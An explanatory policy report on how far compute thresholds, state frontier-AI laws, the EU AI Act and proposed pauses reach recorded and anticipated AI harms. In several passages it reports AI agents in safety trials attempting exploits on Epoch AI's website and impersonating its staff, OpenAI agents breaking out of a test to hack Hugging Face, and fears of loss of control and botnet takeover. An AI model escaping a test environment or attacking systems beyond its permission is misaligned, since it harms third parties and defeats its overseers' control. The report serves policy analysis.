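# Which AI harms restrictions on frontier training address and which they leave untouched

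## The rules, the harms and a test of whether one reaches the other

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at several stages. Some rules apply while a company trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Others apply when a company releases a system, or when somebody uses one for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to hire. The choice of stage matters because AI harms come from very different systems, and a rule prevents only the harms whose causes it affects.

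In late October 2026 a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, was running trials of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer with little human direction. The agents, which ran on publicly available frontier models, attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms from AI, lists the episode as Incident 1828. A much older entry, on the database's *Enterprise AI systems* page, concerns a less advanced program. According to press reports, Amazon worked between 2014 and 2017 on an experimental tool that scored job applicants. The tool learned from a decade of résumés, most of them apparently from men, and its rankings allegedly showed a gender bias.

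A limit on training large models has some bearing on the Epoch case, because agents learn to look for weaknesses in a website through very large amounts of training. It has no bearing on the hiring tool, because nobody in those years trained any system with as much computation as today's frontier rules specify, and a program that ranks résumés needs only a small fraction of that amount. The problem was the résumés and the plan to rank people by them. A law on hiring software would not stop an agent from probing a web server.

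A single rule for both cases does not work either. A legislature could lower the size threshold of a frontier rule until it covered a résumé scorer, but the rule would then cover nearly every program that learns from data. It would also require the same things of all their makers, such as tests for help with biological weapons. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), writing as lawyers in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a policy on algorithmic discrimination concerns "a meaningfully different subset of systems, actors, and tradeoffs" from one on cybersecurity.

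### Where each rule acts

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Regulators measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

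Compute thresholds, pauses and pacing all apply at this stage. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under a rule. A pause halts the training of models beyond a stated level, while pacing slows the improvement of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Pauses and pacing are training restrictions, meaning they limit, delay or set conditions on the training of frontier models. A compute threshold is part of a training restriction only if the duty it triggers concerns training.

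The developer may then release the model by selling access to it over the internet, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them, which makes it an open-weight model. A deployment licence, which applies at this stage, is official permission that a system needs before anyone releases or operates it, like the permission California requires for driverless taxis.

After release, employers, banks, police forces, swindlers and many others may use a system. A use-based rule applies to what they do with it, whatever its size. A lender who scores applicants has the same duties whether the scores come from a frontier model or a small statistical program. Many such programs are narrow systems, built for one kind of task. Once someone has been injured, only compensation and punishment remain, though the prospect of either may have changed what people did earlier.

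A threshold determines which models a law covers, and the duties attached to it determine what the law requires. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, as selecting models by their training compute and requiring their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could seek damages from a developer who failed to meet these duties, but the bill did not limit the size of a model. A legislature could use the same threshold to require developers to file a form or to ban the models above it.

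Defenders of compute thresholds tend to want them used to decide which models need testing. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that the government restrict only those whose results justify it. It argues that the alternative, running costly tests on every new model, would crush small firms for little gain in safety. The article also concedes that thresholds are "poorly suited" to non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias.

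There is a broader disagreement about whether the law should regulate the model, the company that develops it, or its use. People who favour rules on use argue that these leave developers free to experiment. People who favour rules on models reply that theirs put the burden on developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise both approaches. They argue that rules on use burden developers anyway, because the cost of compliance puts customers off, and that rules on models rest on technical measures that go out of date as methods change. They would have the law apply to large developers, identified by, for example, annual spending on AI research. It could then cover a company's conduct as a whole, including matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as sabotage by insiders.

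That may well be a better way to find the frontier developers, but it does not cover the hiring tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they do not consider how to regulate narrow systems. Amazon spends so much on AI that a law like the one they propose might cover it today, yet duties written for frontier risks would still not apply to its personnel software.

### Four questions

Whether a rule reaches a particular harm comes down to four questions.

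1. Is the system inside the rule's definition?
2. Does the rule act before the harm occurs?
3. Does the duty change the cause of the harm?
4. Does the rule still hold once others have the same capability?

Reading the statute is usually enough to tell whether a definition covers a system, although the drafting can be poor. Arnold and Bernardo would judge any threshold by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how confidently a company can tell whether the law covers it, and how well the threshold keeps up with the technology. They think updating is perhaps the most important part of any AI policy, since a fixed threshold will eventually cover harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, or both.

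Earlier intervention is usually better, with some exceptions. A test before release helps only if it would expose the fault. A criminal penalty comes after the first victim is injured but may prevent further injuries.

Even when everybody complies with a rule, it can fail to prevent a harm if it doesn't address the cause. A developer may be covered by the law and submit an excellent safety plan, and the injury may still result from something the plan had no reason to mention.

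The question about other people's capabilities matters most for rules that bind a few large companies. Their rivals catch up, partly through better methods and partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Arnold and Bernardo accept that rules against specific uses or risks may have to cover such derivatives to stay effective. Open-weight models make this problem harder to control because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them after release.

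A rule reaches a harm when all four answers are yes. It misses the harm when the system falls outside the rule's definition or when the duty does not change the cause. In the cases between, the rule partly reaches the harm because it comes too late for some victims, covers only some of the systems that cause the harm, or works only until the capability spreads.

Neither a compute threshold nor a pause would cover the hiring tool, because it falls outside the definition of what each restricts. A deployment licence would cover it only if the licensing law included hiring software. A use-based rule that made employers check any scoring program for bias before relying on it would cover the tool, apply before the harm occurred and address its cause. It would also keep working however many firms sold such programs, because it applies to the act of hiring. Enforcement would be a real problem, since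 employers might not carry out the check honestly.

The Epoch case is less clear-cut. Epoch AI has not named the models involved, but publicly available frontier models would probably fall above a compute threshold, and a rule on training would have acted early enough. Whether it would have addressed the cause depends on the duty it imposed. A safety plan about mass casualties need not cover what an agent may do to someone else's website, but a halt to training at some earlier level might have left the agents too weak to try. People were also part of the cause, since the first of the three events took place without Epoch's approval or any prior notice from Trajectory. Requiring the owner's permission before running agents near a live website might have helped as much as any rule aimed at the models.

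### The harms on record

Most of what people know about AI harm comes from journalists, whose reports a few organisations collect. Human editors run the AI Incident Database and review each submission. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automatically gathers news in many languages. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by kind, cause and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number at 1,600 incidents so far. The researchers have spot-checked the sorting but have not finished validating it systematically.

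All the incident counts are rising. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2023 figure was about 149, calculated from the 56.4% increase for 2024 that RockCyber, a consultancy, quotes from the previous year's index. The database has since grown faster. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026). The database grew by 148 entries from May to July 2026. The newest entry in mid-November was number 1828, which implies another 210 in three and a half months.

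The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from roughly 18,935 on 10 November. The total needs more careful reading because it combines incidents, in which harm happened, with hazards, in which harm plausibly could happen. The hazards added on 2 December included Elon Musk's warnings, in interviews and podcasts, that AI might lead to human extinction. Counting incidents alone, Stanford HAI found a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

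*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the OECD's records with two smaller collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. After screening the OECD's entries for actual harm and removing duplicates, it counted 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the two smaller collections and 6,129 from the OECD alone. The total is probably the best single figure available for recorded AI harms.

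For the split by kind, the AI Incident Database gives counts for 988 incidents, which a language model classified under MIT's scheme.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| All other kinds | 40 | 4% |

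A growing share of incidents involves deliberate misuse. On a larger set of incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% to malicious actors overall and 57% in 2025 alone. Most of the misuse (329 of 426 incidents) falls under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a category that includes humiliating or sexual imagery. The shares of this category and of false or misleading information have risen every year since 2022, while the share of incidents caused by systems that did not work well has fallen every year since 2021. Around half of all reports now involve tools that generate images, voices or video, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Reports of unfair discrimination have fallen relative to reports of toxic content, which is classed in the same group. That does not necessarily mean that employers and agencies discriminate less, because reporters may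 have turned to newer subjects.

None of these classifications includes training compute, so they cannot show directly how many of the harms a compute threshold would have caught. They do allow a rough comparison with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI mainly by how it is used. Based on the MIT tracker's classifications, 3% of incidents would fall in the Act's prohibited category and 35% in its high-risk category. The remaining incidents, more than 60%, fall outside the two strictest tiers of the broadest use-based law in force, although lighter duties, such as labelling synthetic media, may apply to some of them.

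Most of the incidents also occurred after deployment: 958 of the 988 in the table, compared with 22 before. Rules on training are still relevant, because a fault that injures somebody after release may originate in training. Training can also do harm itself. The OECD's monitor lists Anthropic's use of around 500,000 pirated books to train its Claude model, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement. A cap on compute would not have addressed the cause of that harm, which was the source of the books.

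### What press reports leave out

The 148 entries from May to July 2026 include 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence, 18 on robotaxis and other machines, 11 on agents and cybersecurity, and only 5 on economic harms such as the scoring of job applicants. Many of the political entries concern Kosovo because Atherton came across reports of manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that someone who picked a different country would have produced a different cluster.

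Incident counts depend on more than one editor's choices. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate these factors for American chatbot users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Entries in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025. More reporting, more use or more frequent harm per use could each have contributed to that rise.

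Using OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 2.4 million conversations included a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By that estimate, a dozen entries represented millions of conversations. Conversations in which users raised the subject tripled, from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the proportion that went badly fell from around 60% to around 33%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' users and chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and Mengesha and colleagues give a weight of only 59% to the interpretation that use grew while harm per conversation declined.

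Press records tend to capture events that are sudden, visible and reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists harms that such records miss: growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion, and emotional trouble that builds up over months. None of these involves a single event that could be reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker shows the same gap for harms to society at large. It finds no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, and rates only one incident as causing more than negligible direct environmental damage. These low counts are not evidence that AI has no effect on wages or electricity demand.

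The direction of the bias over time is harder to determine. Public interest in AI increases the number of reports, but familiarity makes each mishap less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, weighs both effects and offers only a suspicion that underreporting is growing. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which is consistent with either effect.

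Companies' own disclosures add little to the record of AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues were able to compare companies' US securities filings from before and after 1,901 incidents, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Legal duties to report are also limited. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities with no mandate to publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of frontier developers. Both require reports only of security breaches, loss of control and catastrophic harm, and not, for example, of a biased hiring program. Such laws define catastrophic harm by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

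### Recorded and anticipated harms

Much of the case for frontier rules concerns harms that have not happened yet, and a count of past incidents is not evidence for or against those. Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited their 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous year's edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the new one leaves to other bodies. Harms like the hiring tool's are therefore outside the 2026 report's scope, however much evidence there is for them.

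Within that scope they sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the evidence is uneven in all three. Scams, blackmail and intimate imagery made without consent are well documented, but nobody has good data on how common they are. Manipulation by AI works in experiments and has occurred in the real world, but it isn't widespread. Fabricated information and flawed code are common malfunctions. Early evidence on jobs showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

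Biological weapons are an anticipated harm. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make them. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that an attack has happened. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's command with no clear way to regain it, is more speculative. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence dated before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Their judgement predates the Epoch case, but attempted exploits on one website fall far short of the loss of control they describe.

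Hacking has been moving from the anticipated harms to those already happening. In 2024 the Transformer article listed catastrophic cyberattacks among the "anticipated" risks, alongside biological weapons. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. The MIT tracker still has very few incidents under cyberattacks, but the OECD's entries for 1 December 2026 include a breach of Canadian government networks in which the attackers used AI-assisted tools. The breach affected 4,600 people and organisations and compromised 125,000 documents.

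## What the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds catch

Four of the main AI laws use training compute to identify the models that need special attention. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross either threshold, but outsiders have to guess, and in December 2026 their guesses turned out to have been too high.

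### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the text through the model to get a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (another name for a weight). It then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That comes to roughly six operations for every parameter and every token:

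training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from 2024, provides two examples. One version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 but less than half the American threshold of 10^26. The smaller model falls below both thresholds.

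If a developer keeps the number of parameters or tokens secret, the other method is to multiply the number of processors by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI processor, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of them a year.

The same method works for an image generator. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight model from 2022, took about 150,000 A100-hours to train, according to its developers' model card. Even at the chips' full speed, which no real training run achieves, that is 1.7 × 10^23 operations, a sixtieth of the European threshold. People could still use the model to make convincing fake photographs.

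Lenders seldom publish how they build their credit scores, but generous assumptions can put an upper limit on the compute involved. If a score uses 100 facts about each applicant, and the lender fits it to ten million past loans by going through the data 1,000 times, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 operations. An A100 could in principle finish these in a fiftieth of a second. The European threshold is more than a trillion times higher.

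### What the laws require above the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines that risk broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the model is exempted, the developer must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

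The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 for the stricter duties if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its test results and how many people and businesses use it. This power covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes credit-scoring systems, but the Act separately treats credit scoring as a high-risk use.

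California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

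Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a precise statutory meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
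- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very costly harms. A fraud that cost its victims $900 million would not qualify. Nor would a far more expensive cyberattack if human hackers directed the model throughout, since the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. The statute also excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

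A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about any risk it finds, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer must provide a much simpler report, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers of either size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

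The companies decide for themselves what goes into their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this as a deliberate trade. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and in return gets evidence on which to base later laws. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the governor. The weakness is that a company with a mediocre framework can still comply fully with the law. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck 2026) notes that neither state explicitly requires any particular test.

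New York copied California's definitions almost word for word, but its act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Unlike California's SB 53, the act has no protections for whistleblowers.

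Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the third state law built on the same template. Its main addition is an independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the final act omitted it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework, so the audits make compliance more reliable but don't improve a weak framework.

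| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the main duties | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Commission can add models below the line |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Registration; 72-hour incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Independent audits from 2028 |

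None of the four laws limits how large a model may be. New York's comes closest to restricting training, because it bars a large developer from developing a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is tiny compared with the cost of a training run.

John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California's government is already considering going further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with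 independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature agrees, which models the definition covers will matter much more.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Training compute is one of the few numbers a regulator can use to act early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, or count its users before its release. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and that the companies renting out the processors could verify the amount without learning how the model works. Training also gets more expensive as compute rises, so a threshold spares small firms.

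The argument that compute indicates risk rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls fairly predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. People also rely on them more heavily. A developer could evade the threshold by using less compute, but with the same methods, the resulting model would normally be weaker and therefore less dangerous.

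Heim and Koessler conclude from this, much as the Transformer article does, that compute should serve as an initial filter and that tests of the models should determine the rest. Precautions could apply from the start if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary. They think most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute at all.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. A fixed threshold may therefore become obsolete soon after a legislature adopts it. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing laws and overlooks the limited role of thresholds in them. The two sides are closer on the facts than this exchange suggests,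 since Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms will weaken the link between any given threshold and the risk, though they expected this to happen gradually.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) records a concern from California's debate over SB 1047 that a compute threshold would miss smaller models that gained worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating large developers rests partly on the same concern.

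Critics concerned with human rights care less about how well compute predicts capability than about the harms that compute thresholds miss, such as discrimination by Amazon's hiring tool, wrongful refusals of benefits and discriminatory policing. This is a fair criticism of the three state laws, whose definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination at any scale. It applies less to the AI Act, which counts effects on fundamental rights as systemic risks and also regulates many uses directly. The criticism is strongest against a government that relies on a compute threshold alone, an approach Heim and Koessler also reject.

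### Most of 2026's Claude models fall below 10^26

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold by requiring companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. No model known at the time had exceeded 10^26, but leading models seemed certain to do so soon. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, starting from the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, a leading model would have reached about 6 × 10^26 operations by 2026.

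On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, and many used considerably less compute than that. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms.

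The disclosure covers most Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took it as bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, having exceeded 10^26. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and needs a safety framework. But the framework and the reports due at each release have to cover only its frontier models, so neither requirement applies to a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it is.

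Hooker's prediction about the threshold's level has held up well. A threshold meant to mark the frontier now excludes models that have advanced it, three years after the executive order and little more than a year after SB 53. The shift seems to have been faster than the gradual one Heim and Koessler expected. The disclosure also weakens their point about verification, at least for now. Nesov, who follows these numbers closely, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered the estimate after the announcement. The public evidently can't check a developer's compute, though cloud companies may be able to.

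Compute can still be a useful filter if the threshold changes. McCandlish maintains that compute remains an important basis of AI research. Anthropic supported 10^26 in SB 53 only as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, although a company that already publishes safety reports gives up little by supporting a law that requires them.

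A threshold of 10^25 would also cover the largest Llama 3.1, a two-year-old model that is now well behind the frontier. This isn't much of a problem with a revenue test, since only rich companies would have to write frameworks for their older or weaker models. The more serious problem is that the threshold would need to drop again as efficiency improves every year, and each reduction would cover more models that pose no special danger. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless as a reason to raise it.

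Lowering the compute threshold would not fix everything Anthropic hopes it would. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California officials concluded that the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 line, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident would have been an obstacle at any level of compute. It requires death or bodily injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can count only under the last of these. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill,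 SB 1047.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

The formula of six operations per parameter per token describes pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example wrote a trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, that would add 5.6 × 10^23 operations, about 9% of its pretraining compute.

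Improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's capability much more than they raise its compute count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, while its count stayed well below the American threshold of 10^26.

Heim and Koessler would nevertheless exclude this later training from the measurement. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that later training usually adds only around 1% to the total and at most about 14%, and that regulators could hardly remeasure a model after every adjustment. Their figures come from 2024, before reinforcement learning became so prominent. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, according to *AI capabilities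 progress has sped up*. The acceleration began at roughly the time when developers turned to models that reason at length and to more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused it, but a measure confined to pretraining now looks inadequate.

The laws do count later training. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. An explanatory passage in the AI Act also includes generating synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, and this omission matters when a small model learns from a large one. On a plain reading, the large model's own training compute does not count towards the small model's total. Including reinforcement learning would not have brought most of the year's Claude models above the threshold, since backslashN reports McCandlish's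 clarification that Anthropic's figures already include it.

Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after its release. An agent can try a problem many times, check its work and continue for hours, which may improve the result without adding to the training count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on how much compute agents could use in its tests changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that modest limits had already led to underestimates of hacking ability in results from March 2026. A model's danger therefore depends partly on its user's budget, which the developer can't know when training the model.

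### Other ways to decide which models to cover

Capability tests measure something much closer to the risk than compute does, but they are hard to write into a legal definition. AISI's results show that scores depend on how much compute the testers allow. The tests also require a finished model, so a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply. Heim and Koessler would therefore test models already identified by a compute threshold. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch widely used models that are not especially powerful.

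"Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the training methods. In an example from Nesov's comments, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make each operation about three times as productive, a developer could now match it with 10^26, and both models would have the same effective compute. But a regulator would have to know how much each company's secret methods had improved. OpenAI's proposal to measure how well a model predicts text avoids that problem but, as Kaplan points out, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

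Rules based on the size of the developer need no technical measurement. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, annual AI research spending or AI revenue above $500 million, and more than 500 AI employees, alongside training compute above 10^26. It also sets a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. A law of this kind would have covered Anthropic regardless of how efficiently it trained Claude. It could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. SB 53's findings acknowledge that this possibility may call for further legislation.

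SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests do badly on all three criteria, and annual revenue does well. Compute does well on the first two, but Anthropic's disclosure has made it doubtful that outsiders can verify it. The recommendations will not change the law, so 10^26 will remain the threshold until the legislature changes it or Congress overrides the state laws.

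## Proposals to pause or slow frontier training

A pause or slowdown would limit training itself, unlike the four compute-threshold laws. Campaigners have asked for such limits since 2023. In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies also called for limits, although the companies want much less than the campaigners do.

### From the 2023 letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The dangers they listed included propaganda, job automation and the loss of control over civilisation. GPT-4 would have remained available during the pause. No leading laboratory announced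 a pause.

Later proposals replaced the six months with a condition. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that if tests showed dangerous capabilities in one company's model, all the participating companies would stop the relevant work until they had adequate precautions. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement didn't specify how to measure superintelligence or how to enforce the ban.

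A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) filled in both details in a draft international agreement. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor smaller ones, and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and what they compute. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The limit is low enough to rule out training another model like the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is unremarkable by now and took six times as much compute. People could still use existing models.

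### Calls from inside the companies

The 2026 proposals respond to a more specific fear, that AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. AI systems now do much of the work of building the next AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Capabilities could outpace checks if this process speeds up and needs fewer and fewer people, with an intelligence explosion as the extreme case.

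*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, names this loss of understanding and control as the danger. By late 2026, it had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of both Anthropic and OpenAI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. This effort would not by itself limit training.

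In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the 2023 letter made little sense at the time because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei now supports slowing down because AI is speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay also lists bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among AI's risks.

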